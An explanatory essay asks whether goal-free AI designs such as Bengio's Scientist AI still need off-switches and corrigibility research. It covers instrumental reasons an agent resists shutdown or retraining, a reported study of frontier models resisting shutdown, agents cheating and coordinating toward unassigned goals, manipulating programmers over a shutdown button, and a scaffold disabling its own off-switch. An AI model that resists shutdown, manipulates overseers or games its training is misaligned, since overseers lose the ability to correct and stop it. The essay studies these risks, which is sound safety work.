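# Do AI systems designed without goals still need off-switches and corrigibility research?

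## Background: goal-free AI, off-switches and corrigibility

A goal-free AI system can answer questions, forecast events and give reasons for its forecasts, but it has no preferences about what happens in the world. AI safety researchers are interested in such designs because an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers, may have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it. A system without preferences should lack that reason. Its builders might then wonder whether they can leave out the off-switch, and whether corrigibility research, which studies how to make AI accept correction, is still useful to them.

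The best-developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Earlier researchers who studied "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, mostly asked how to contain one that was already superintelligent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to train the system so that it is very unlikely to acquire preferences in the first place. Recent events have strengthened the case for this approach. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated toward goals that nobody gave them.

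### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

In the 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and that it otherwise always succeeds. The chance of coffee is 90 percent if the robot leaves its off-switch alone and close to 100 percent if it disables the switch first. A robot that ranks its actions only by the chance of coffee will therefore disable the switch. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, and it places no value on its own existence, but staying on makes it more likely to get the coffee.

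Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, had made the same argument about a chess-playing machine, adding that it would also try to copy itself and acquire resources. Self-preservation here is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this point in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few intermediate aims because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He included survival among these aims on the condition that the agent's goal extends some way into the future.

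Bostrom's list also includes goal-content integrity. An agent's present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still has that goal, so the agent has a reason to stop people from changing the goal. Bostrom thought this was even more fundamental than survival for software, since a program can switch bodies or copy itself exactly. The agent therefore has a reason to resist not only shutdown but also retraining, the ordinary way developers fix a model.

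In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument and found partial support for it. Even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice leans toward preserving those desires and toward options that leave less to chance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objected to inferring that an agent will resist shutdown from the fact that staying on is useful to it. An agent may have many goals, and staying on may serve one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Its behavior therefore can't be inferred without specifying all its goals and their weights. Thorstad added that a catastrophe would set back many goals, which weakens the argument in the situations where resistance would matter most. These objections lower the odds that any particular agent will resist, but the agent still has a reason to do so, which must be weighed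 against its other goals.

There is some evidence that real systems resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models. They reported that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 percent or less in two of the three. Thorstad advised caution because this was one study of one task with nothing harmful at stake, and because the resistance disappeared in three leading models when a Google DeepMind team clarified the instructions.

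The tests and the theoretical argument both concern systems with a task to complete, such as the models in Schlatter's study and the coffee robot.

### Corrigibility and the trouble with a shutdown button

In 2015 four researchers, three of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and one at Oxford, gave the opposite property its name. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the word "corrigible" to an agent that tolerates or assists outside correction, and they ask for at least the following:

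1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

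Later writers often work on a narrower problem. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This version no longer requires honesty or the repair of safety measures.

Programmers can easily make a weak program stop at the press of a button. The difficulty starts, Soares and colleagues write, when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. They show why this fails with a model that has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. For its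 ordinary work the agent has a scoring rule that the programmers do not fully trust. If they press, it receives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down. When it chooses its opening action, it therefore values each option at

P(no press) × *v* + P(press) × *c*

where *v* is the score that ordinary work would bring after that action.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50 percent chance of pressing the off-switch. The agent can give up 1 point to either talk them out of it, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 percent.

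| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 | prevents the press |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | leaves them alone |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | causes the press |

With these numbers, a reward below 7.75 gives the agent reason to prevent the button press, and a reward above 10.25 gives it reason to cause one. The safe range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating people. If it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues prove the general result. They regard too high a reward as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that people will press it.

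One could set the reward for shutting down to exactly what the agent would have received from ordinary work, but that amount changes as the agent learns and acts. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery would lose a lot by shutting down. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique recalculates the reward so that shutting down and continuing always have equal value to the agent. The corrected agent shuts down on command and will not give up any utility to influence whether the command comes.

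The correction brings two new faults, though. Because the agent gets full compensation in either case, it will not give up any points to keep its shutdown ability intact. An agent writing control software for heavy machinery, for example, would leave out the shutdown feature if making the machines obey the signal were at all inconvenient. The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If a coin toss brings it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The formula counts only cases without a press, so it gives 10, and the agent builds the arm.

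Soares and colleagues had no solution in 2015, though other researchers have since proposed several methods. They stressed that they did not expect anyone to install literal buttons with these techniques. They used the button as a small model of the larger problem of how to build a powerful system that has no incentive to resist its creators. They rejected leaving the incentive in place and blocking the ways an agent might act on it. In their view, it is unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a smarter system may find a way around the obstacle, and because any code that searches for a way around it is already dangerous.

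On this point, the corrigibility researchers and the Scientist AI team start from the same intuition. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* describes corrigible agents as those with no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators, and a system with no goals would meet that description automatically. The 2015 list is harder to satisfy because it includes repairing a broken off-switch, which a system with no goals will not do.

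### How Scientist AI works

Scientist AI treats text as evidence about the world, and the first step is to change how the training data represent that text. People write to persuade, entertain and boast, and some of what they write is false. A model that learns to continue such text can pick up the writers' goals and falsehoods along with the facts. LawZero therefore rewrites most sources as records of who said what. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. If the internet were flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat", an ordinary language model would tend to repeat it. In the rewritten data, each copy would be one more fact about the people who say it.

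Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs go into the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as "someone claimed x", and the system treats the truth of x as a hidden quantity to estimate.

The core network, the Predictor, does the estimating. (Earlier papers from the same group use the names "inference machine" and "estimator".) People give it a question *y* in a context *x*, and it returns a probability, Q(*y* | *x*). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from prior assumptions once one takes the data into account:

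P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, D_n is the dataset of *n* rewritten examples, and P_n is the posterior that Q should approximate. The Predictor can answer in one quick pass. For harder questions, a companion network called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several such lines of reasoning. People can read the statements afterwards to see what an answer was based on.

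Bengio and colleagues define honesty narrowly, calling a Predictor honest if it is calibrated and non-strategic. An honest Predictor's answers depend only on the prior, the model and the data, not on the effects of giving them. Such a Predictor can still be wrong if the data are limited, the prior is bad or it has too little computing power. To prevent strategic answers, the designers require consequence-invariance, which means that training never favors a Predictor for the effects its answers would have.

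A Predictor only returns numbers, so LawZero surrounds it with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that sends it queries and decides what to release or do. If a use requires some agency, the designers put it in the scaffold, where people can audit the criteria. The scaffold also runs the guardrail. Before releasing an answer or carrying out an action, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it goes ahead and if it abstains. It compares the two as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the probability of harm is 0.1 percent when abstaining and 1 percent when answering, the log-odds for answering are higher by about 2.3. If the difference exceeds a threshold the designers have set, the system returns no prediction, and a safe fallback can take over.

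The 2026 paper's safety argument covers hidden goals inside the Predictor. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes from lack of data or computing power, or the safety of agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify the rewriting step only as a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues describe work on the system as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

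The argument that this arrangement is not an agent draws on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which breaks agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favors winning over losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its observations has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one category double weight. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

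Scientist AI limits affordances and goal-directedness while allowing intelligence to grow. The Predictor's only action is to output a probability, and the training procedure aims to leave it with no preferred outcome. The 2025 paper claims that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would be enough to prevent most such cases. The design still restricts two because "redundancy is essential in safety protocols", particularly for a property that comes in degrees. The paper also acknowledges that agency could return. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. The combination would then pursue the goal even though the Predictor had none.

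### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does a goal-free AI need corrigibility?" can mean at least three things.

The question may be about off-switches. An off-switch is any mechanism outside the AI's own reasoning that lets people stop it, such as a power cut, a revoked key or a rule that halts the servers. The possibility that an AI will resist being stopped is only one reason to have one. People may also want to stop a Predictor because it has a fault, because its answers on some subject are badly wrong, or because somebody has built it into a harmful agent. The LawZero safety argument excludes the last two cases, so it cannot by itself show that an off-switch is unnecessary.

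The question may instead be about incentive-level safeguards, which are design features that leave a system with no reason to prevent its own shutdown or correction. Goal-free design is itself such a safeguard, if it works. Developers must still decide whether to add another in case it doesn't, for instance by training the system to be indifferent to shutdown. That decision depends on how confident people can be that the Predictor has no goals and will not acquire any, and on whether the extra training could itself cause harm. These considerations have little bearing on whether to install an off-switch.

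The question may also be whether the field still needs corrigibility research, which depends on what other AI systems get built. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that companies may go ahead with powerful agents despite the risks, and they designed Scientist AI partly as a guardrail for such agents. Those agents would have goals, so all the difficulties with the shutdown button would apply to them even if every Predictor were perfectly indifferent.

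The answers can therefore differ. A developer could fit an off-switch to a Predictor, add no further incentive-level safeguards, and still fund corrigibility research for the agents that the Predictor will check. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might think the case for a hard shutdown problem is too weak to justify much of that research, but still insist on the switch.

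## Why a system without goals would have no reason to resist shutdown

The coffee robot disables its off-switch because being off would cost it the coffee. If it had no preference for coffee, or for anything else in the world, that reason would disappear. Someone could build on this to argue that corrigibility research is redundant for a goal-free system:

1. A system resists shutdown only if staying on serves something it prefers.
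2. A goal-free system has no preferences about what happens in the world, and that includes whether it stays on.
3. It therefore has no reason to resist shutdown. It has no reason to resist retraining either, since it has no goal to protect.
4. Corrigibility research looks for ways to remove or outweigh a system's reasons for resisting.
5. For a goal-free system, that research has nothing to work on.

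Few researchers would deny that goals can make a system resist shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal and technical means of halting AI agents, treats resistance as expected in any sufficiently goal-directed system. Thornley defines the shutdown problem only for agents that pursue goals. Thorstad widens it to cover any request to shut down, not only a button press, but keeps that restriction. The problem as they define it does not arise for a Predictor.

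These writers show that having goals is enough to give a system a reason to resist. The redundancy argument depends on the reverse, that a system without goals will not resist, and this does not follow automatically. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that a language model that learns to predict human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. It might then resist shutdown because people and fictional robots in its training text do so, rather than as a means to a goal.

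A defender of the argument can reply that a model which reliably acts to stay on has a preference for staying on, wherever that preference came from. This reply preserves the claim that resistance requires a preference, but makes it true almost by definition. It also makes a goal-free system harder to build, because the builder must keep out copied preferences as well as calculated ones. Scientist AI relies on its rewriting step to keep out the copied ones. When a robot in a novel begs for its life, that step records the plea as a fact about the novel.

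A system can also obstruct shutdown without preferring anything. If hospital staff asked a Predictor how many patients would suffer if they turned it off, and it greatly overestimated the number, they might leave a faulty system running. This would not be resistance, and better incentives would not prevent it.

The argument also cannot rest on the system being unaware of its off-switch. According to *The Law of Stop*, AI, unlike other engineered systems, can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that Scientist AI would have "no situational awareness and no persistent goals" (situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it). A LessWrong commenter called this a stretch, since a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself. The 2026 design supports the commenter's point about awareness,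 because it requires the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer. The Predictor could therefore estimate which answers would lead its operators to switch it off, and only its lack of a preference between being on and off would keep that estimate from affecting its answers.

### Bengio's 2023 post

The idea goes back to *AI Scientists*, a 2023 blog post in which Bengio suggested that there may be a way to build very useful AI systems that "completely avoid the issue of AI alignment", the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. He worried that an AI might protect itself from shutdown by controlling people or by "turning us off". He argued that people could get an AI's benefits without solving alignment if it could deliver them without acting in the world.

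Bengio's remark about avoiding alignment referred to a slightly different design, with two neural networks. One, the "AI Scientist", would only generate theories that fit the data, like a physicist who never runs an experiment. He considered it the safest kind of AI, since it "has no goal and it does not plan". The other would learn from the first to answer questions, and he called it the "AI Agent" because people could use its answers to plan and act. The Predictor of 2026 answers questions, so it functions like the network Bengio then called an agent. His remark therefore needs further support before it applies to the Predictor, and the 2026 paper tries to provide it.

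In the same post, Bengio wrote that alignment research "should be intensified", and he pointed out that a method for building safe AI would not prevent other people from building unsafe AI. He suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers could prove them safe.

Nobody appears to have stated outright that goal-free design makes corrigibility work unnecessary. Bengio's 2023 wording comes closest, and his later statements are more guarded. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin, he said that "we should try multiple approaches" because the stakes are so high. He guaranteed only that the AI would not do something bad "of its own accord", and he described plans for a Scientist AI that acts as an agent, using the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden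 Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, lists resistance to shutdown among the risks of current training methods, but it presents the case for Scientist AI as dependent on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a work on AI agent design, recommends combining non-agentic verifiers, corrigibility and human oversight. Readers may thus infer the five-step argument from the Scientist AI proposal, but the proposal's proponents have not defended the argument's last step.

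### What training may and may not reward

The middle of the argument, that a goal-free system has no reason to resist, is LawZero's own position. Fornasiere and colleagues write that an intelligent system with many possible actions but no goal-directedness "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction." In a 2025 talk, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared such a system to the laws of physics, which predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

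Unlike the laws of physics, however, the Predictor comes from training, which might give it the goal of accuracy. A system that pursued accuracy could make the world easier to predict, or keep itself running so that it could go on predicting. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In his talk, Bengio gives the example of a system trained to minimize the errors it makes after its release, which would have an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power.

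Their answer is to restrict how the Predictor is trained. It learns by reducing a penalty, *J*, which must be zero when its answers match the Bayesian posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The penalty, the rule that updates the network, and the rule that decides which saved version (or "checkpoint") to keep may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what its released answers did, are likely to do, or would ideally do in the world.

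| What the developers do | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Teach the Predictor to forecast the effects of an action, including the release of one of its own answers | Yes |
| Choose between saved versions by how well they fit the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Choose between saved versions by their errors in the months after release | No |
| Reward answers that led users to good results | No |
| Adjust the network to reduce errors it expects to make in the future | No |
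| Record what happened after release and add it to the data for a later training run | Yes |

Suppose operators ask the Predictor how likely it is to have a serious fault, and will switch it off if it answers 50 percent or more. The evidence supports 70 percent. Under log loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, the honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.61, and an answer of 40 percent has one of 0.79. Training with this penalty alone favors the honest answer, even though it leads to shutdown. Now suppose the developers also subtract 0.30 from the penalty of any version that stays in service. The answer of 40 percent then has an expected penalty of 0.49, which is lower than the honest answer's 0.61. The restriction forbids this bonus, even if the developers added it for an innocent reason, such as rewarding reliability.

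The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which Bengio and colleagues consider a further obstacle to any strategy that depends on remembering earlier steps. For example, if an operator mentioned in one conversation that they were thinking of switching it off, it could not act on this in another unless somebody included the information in the later question.

### The rule as a symmetry

A ban on certain training signals is a rule about code. Bengio and colleagues also want to know what a lack of preference would look like in the Predictor's answers. They start from the idea, which Fornasiere and colleagues put in plain words, that a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry" by favoring one outcome over another when all else is equal. A system without goals should leave such symmetries intact. The formal condition is

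Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

The left side is still the Predictor's probability for *y* in context *x*. The new symbol, σ (sigma), is a shuffle, a reversible relabeling that pairs each possible world with another. σ*x* and σ*y* are the context and statement after the relabeling.

A shuffle is permitted only if it leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. The equation must hold for every permitted shuffle, as long as the relabeled question is still one the Predictor can take.

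Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether laboratory A or laboratory B gets a grant. Swapping heads and tails changes nothing about the past and leaves both chances at 50 percent, so it is a permitted shuffle. It turns "A gets the grant" into "B gets the grant", so the condition requires the Predictor to give these two statements the same probability. A Predictor that gave A a higher probability, perhaps because A would give it more computing power, would violate the condition. If the past already favored A, for example because the committee had ranked it higher, the swap would change the probabilities and the condition would not forbid a higher number for A.

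The Bayesian posterior, the target of training, always satisfies the condition. The proof takes a few lines:

P_n(σ*y* | σ*x*) = P_0(σ*y* | σ*x*, D_n)
= P_0(σ*y* | σ*x*, σD_n)
= P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n)
= P_n(*y* | *x*)

The first line is the definition of the posterior. Shuffles do not change the past, and the dataset D_n lies in the past, so we can replace D_n with σD_n. The shuffle now applies to everything in the expression, and we can remove it because shuffles do not change prior probabilities. This leaves the posterior for the original question.

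Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to the penalty and to the training process. The penalty must be the same for a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart, and training must be as likely to turn one Predictor into another as to turn the first one's counterpart into the second's. They don't require the Predictor itself to pass at every stage, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors that will almost certainly break the symmetry. A Predictor can also pass without being any good, for example by answering 50 percent to every question.

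*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, proposes "consequence-blind" oracles, which choose predictions without considering their effects and so have no incentive to manipulate the world. The 2026 paper turns this idea into a mathematical condition that one can check against the training target.

### A worked example: the random walk

Forecasts that influence what they forecast are the hardest test of this idea, because a system can then be both accurate and manipulative. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent becomes the actual chance. Since every forecast in that range is accurate, a penalty for inaccuracy does not limit where the Predictor sends the marker.

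The symmetry does limit it. Reflecting the line around zero turns right into left and position 3 into position −3. If the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely, the reflection is a permitted shuffle. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | *z*) = 1 − Q(right | −*z*)

In other words, its forecasts for a step to the right at any position and at the mirror position must add up to 1. Here are three ways a Predictor might forecast, with numbers chosen to stay inside the allowed range:

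| Position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steering toward 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Steering toward 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The symmetry requirement rules out the Predictor that steers toward 2, whose hidden goal an accuracy requirement would have allowed. Its forecasts at mirror-image positions should add up to 1, but those at 1 and −1 add up to 1.50, and those at 2 and −2 add up to 1.25. At position 0, which is its own mirror image, the forecast should be 0.50 but is 0.75.

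But the Predictor that steers toward 0 satisfies the condition, because each pair adds up to 1. It pulls the marker back to 0 from both sides, but the reflection leaves 0 where it is, so there is nothing to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. The condition rules out preferences between outcomes that some shuffle can exchange, and a Predictor can satisfy it while still having other kinds of preference.

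The result also depends on the prior. If the prior were certain that the released Predictor would steer toward 2, instead of treating all forecasts alike, the reflection would change the prior and would no longer count as a permitted shuffle. Bengio and colleagues note that a Predictor matching such a prior would satisfy the definition, and that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They write that the definition gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior."

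A variant of the example gives much stronger protection. The marker sits on a circle, like the hand of a 12-hour clock, and we spin it at random just after releasing the Predictor. Every hour is equally likely as a starting point, and rotating the clock by any number of hours is a permitted shuffle. No hour stays in place under all of these rotations, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer toward any particular hour.

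### Applying the rule to shutdown

The conclusion that this symmetry makes a Predictor indifferent to shutdown is an inference from Bengio and colleagues' definitions, not a result they claim. They do list the loss of people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system among the harms that their bound on dangerous Predictors should make rare.

If the past leaves a 10 percent chance that people switch the Predictor off in the coming year, a shuffle that exchanged this outcome with "the Predictor keeps running" would raise that chance to 90 percent. The definition does not permit this shuffle because it changes the prior. If the chance were exactly 50 percent, an exchange would be possible, but a running Predictor goes on answering questions, and people go on making decisions with its answers. The shuffle would have to find an equally likely counterpart for each of these later events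 too. Bengio and colleagues stress that, except in simple cases, a shuffle cannot just exchange a statement with its negation and must "preserve the logic of the entire world".

The definition will therefore usually not require a Predictor to treat "switched off" and "still running" alike. "Still running" may be like position 0 on the number line. If no available shuffle moves it, a Predictor could favor it and still meet the definition.

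A finer comparison may be possible, though. Bengio and colleagues use one to argue that any objective that rewards a Predictor for bringing about certain outcomes will also break the symmetry. They assume that chance events in the future are uniformly random, which lets them divide the future into equally likely pieces. Suppose the year is divided into ten equally likely futures, one of which contains a shutdown. A permitted shuffle can exchange that future with any of the other nine. A penalty that included a bonus for staying on would treat the exchanged futures differently and so fail the test. The formal rule can therefore catch a reward for staying on even though it can't exchange the two outcomes as wholes.

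It is uncertain how much this helps. Bengio and colleagues offer it as an informal argument, not a theorem, and state it for outcomes with equal prior probability. The strength of the protection also depends on how many counterpart outcomes the Predictor's language can express. The counterpart of "people switch the Predictor off" would be something like "the Predictor keeps running and these particular chance events occur", and the Predictor only takes questions of limited length. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence "a critical caveat" but do not analyze it. They also leave the exact relationship between the formal symmetry and the ban on training signals to future work, and say the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behavior.

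The argument about shutdown therefore relies mainly on the ban. The ban excludes every training signal based on the effects of releasing answers, and staying in service is one such effect, so no matching pair of futures is needed. The plain-language rule from Fornasiere and colleagues is similarly broad. They ask that the Predictor and every update to it be invariant to "any choice of utility function over downstream effects", which would include a utility function that values staying on. Developers can also check compliance with the ban more easily than they can check the symmetry, since they can read the training code and look for forbidden signals.

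The training target, the posterior, supports the same conclusion because it depends only on the prior and the data. If the posterior probability of a serious fault is 70 percent, a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly will report 70 percent whether or not the report leads to its shutdown. This holds even if no shuffle can exchange being on with being off.

But the ban only removes pressure toward staying on, and the finished network may still have that tendency. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, argues that the model that best predicts the data may be a goal-seeking system, because such systems are general problem solvers. A commenter replied that the post imagines an advanced agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers build predictors by fitting models to past observations. The reply fits Scientist AI, which trains on a fixed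 dataset and so gets no reward for influencing the future. But this kind of training does not rule out a goal-seeking system that does well by fitting past data. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the approach will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. If such a system emerged, it would still be true that a goal-free system has no reason to resist shutdown, but the developers would not have built a goal-free system.

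The ban also applies only to the Predictor, so the scaffold may still take consequences into account. Suppose a developer who cares about reliability writes a scaffold that picks whichever action gives the service the best chance of still running tomorrow. The Predictor's honest estimates are 90 percent if the off-switch is left alone and 99 percent if it is disabled. The scaffold will then disable the switch unless the guardrail counts this as a harm and blocks it. The whole system would resist shutdown for the same reason as the coffee robot, even though the Predictor had no preference. The cause would be a line of code in the scaffold that anyone could read and delete.

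## Checking the evidence that a trained system has no goals

An auditor can find a dangerous line in the scaffold by reading it, but the Predictor is a neural network whose behavior comes from a huge set of learned numbers that nobody wrote. Reading its training code isn't enough, because code with no forbidden signals can still produce a network with a hidden goal. Evidence about the finished network therefore has to be indirect, and the most developed piece is a theorem from the 2026 paper about how often training could go wrong.

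### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues start from a harm that the designers choose, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. They call a Predictor dangerous if running it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that refuses every question. The limit covers the whole period of use, while the guardrail's threshold covers one answer at a time. The guardrail takes its estimates of harm from the same Predictor, so a dangerous Predictor must underestimate harm badly or many times over. Otherwise the guardrail would block it. The theorem is

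P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues group Predictors into narrow "loss bands" by the penalty *J*, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Before training, the network's weights are random, and each band contains some mixture of safe and dangerous Predictors. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at that point. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band, at any step. Training is supposed to move Predictors into bands with a lower penalty, so the comparison is made within each band to test whether training favors the dangerous ones among Predictors of similar quality.

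The proof takes four lines. P_t stands for probabilities after *t* steps of training, and B for a band:

P_t(dangerous) = Σ_B P_t(B) × P_t(dangerous | B)
≤ Σ_B P_t(B) × C_bad × P_0(dangerous | B)
≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_B P_t(B)
= C_bad × R_shell

The first line adds up the chance of a dangerous Predictor over all the bands. The second applies the definition of C_bad, and the third that of R_shell. The chances of ending up in each band add up to 1, which gives the last line. Here is an example with invented numbers, looking only at the end of training:

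| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High penalty | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 10% |
| Medium penalty | 4 in a million | 12 in a million | 30% |
| Low penalty | 2 in a million | 10 in a million | 60% |

R_shell, the largest dangerous share in any band, is 4 in a million, from the medium band. C_bad, the largest increase in that share, is 5, from the low band. Multiplying them gives the theorem's upper bound on the risk, 20 in a million. The actual risk is lower, 9.8 in a million, because the two largest values come from different bands.

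The proof assumes that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that the random starting numbers could not have produced. This is a weak assumption, because a share can't exceed 1, so with a limited number of bands some finite C_bad always exists. But if C_bad were 250,000 in the example, the bound would be 1, and the theorem would be true but useless. The protection depends on R_shell and C_bad both being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and C_bad to be small because consequence-invariance leaves training with no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors.

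Even a tiny bound would show that the system is safe only under some further conditions:

- The posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use.
- The data contain enough information to reveal the hazard. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard the data never hinted at counts as safe.
- Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer people toward harm.
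- The training questions include a minimum share about harm, so that errors on them add to the penalty.
- Only one Predictor is in use. Bengio and colleagues leave groups of interacting Predictors to future work.

The guardrail's rule does not guarantee the condition on the posterior, because many answers can each pass the check while their small increases in risk add up. Suppose a hundred answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, well under the threshold. If the increases add, they total 5, which raises the harm's probability from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. Bengio and colleagues write that developers must check the condition on the posterior, or assume it, for each harm and each way of using the system.

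### The chatbot example

To give a sense of how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. A chatbot would do this gradually, so the Predictor would have to rate a long series of harmful replies as safe. They suppose 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 wrong ratings, and that 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them is

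0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Nearly all of this comes from assuming that the errors are independent. A network produces every answer from the same learned numbers, so its errors often have a common source. Suppose one Predictor in a million has learned to treat cheerful messages as proof that a user is well, and the chatbot's flattery keeps users cheerful while it cuts them off from their friends. That Predictor will make all 10,000 errors for that reason. Even if the other Predictors err independently and each error still occurs about 1 percent of the time, the share of Predictors that make every error is now at least 10^−6. C_bad is at least 1, because its definition includes the moment before training starts, so the bound cannot fall below 10^−6 either.

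The result depends on how many separate things have to go wrong, assuming each has a 1 percent chance:

| Separate faults needed | What they might be | Share of Predictors with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A new mistake for every reply | 10^−20,000 |
| 100 | One blind spot for each user | 10^−200 |
| 3 | Three blind spots that together cover all users | 10^−6 |
| 1 | One blind spot that covers all users | 10^−2 |

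Bengio and colleagues anticipate this objection. They correctly note that the theorem does not assume independent errors, since R_shell is the actual share of Predictors with the whole pattern of errors, however the errors are related. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem. But 10^−20,000 is not an estimate of R_shell, and estimating it requires knowing how often errors share a cause. Bengio and colleagues might add that a Predictor with such a broad blind spot would have a higher penalty, and that training might seldom end in its band. That could lower the true risk but not R_shell, which takes the worst band whether or not training ends there, although a sharper version of the theorem in the paper's appendix keeps the bands separate.

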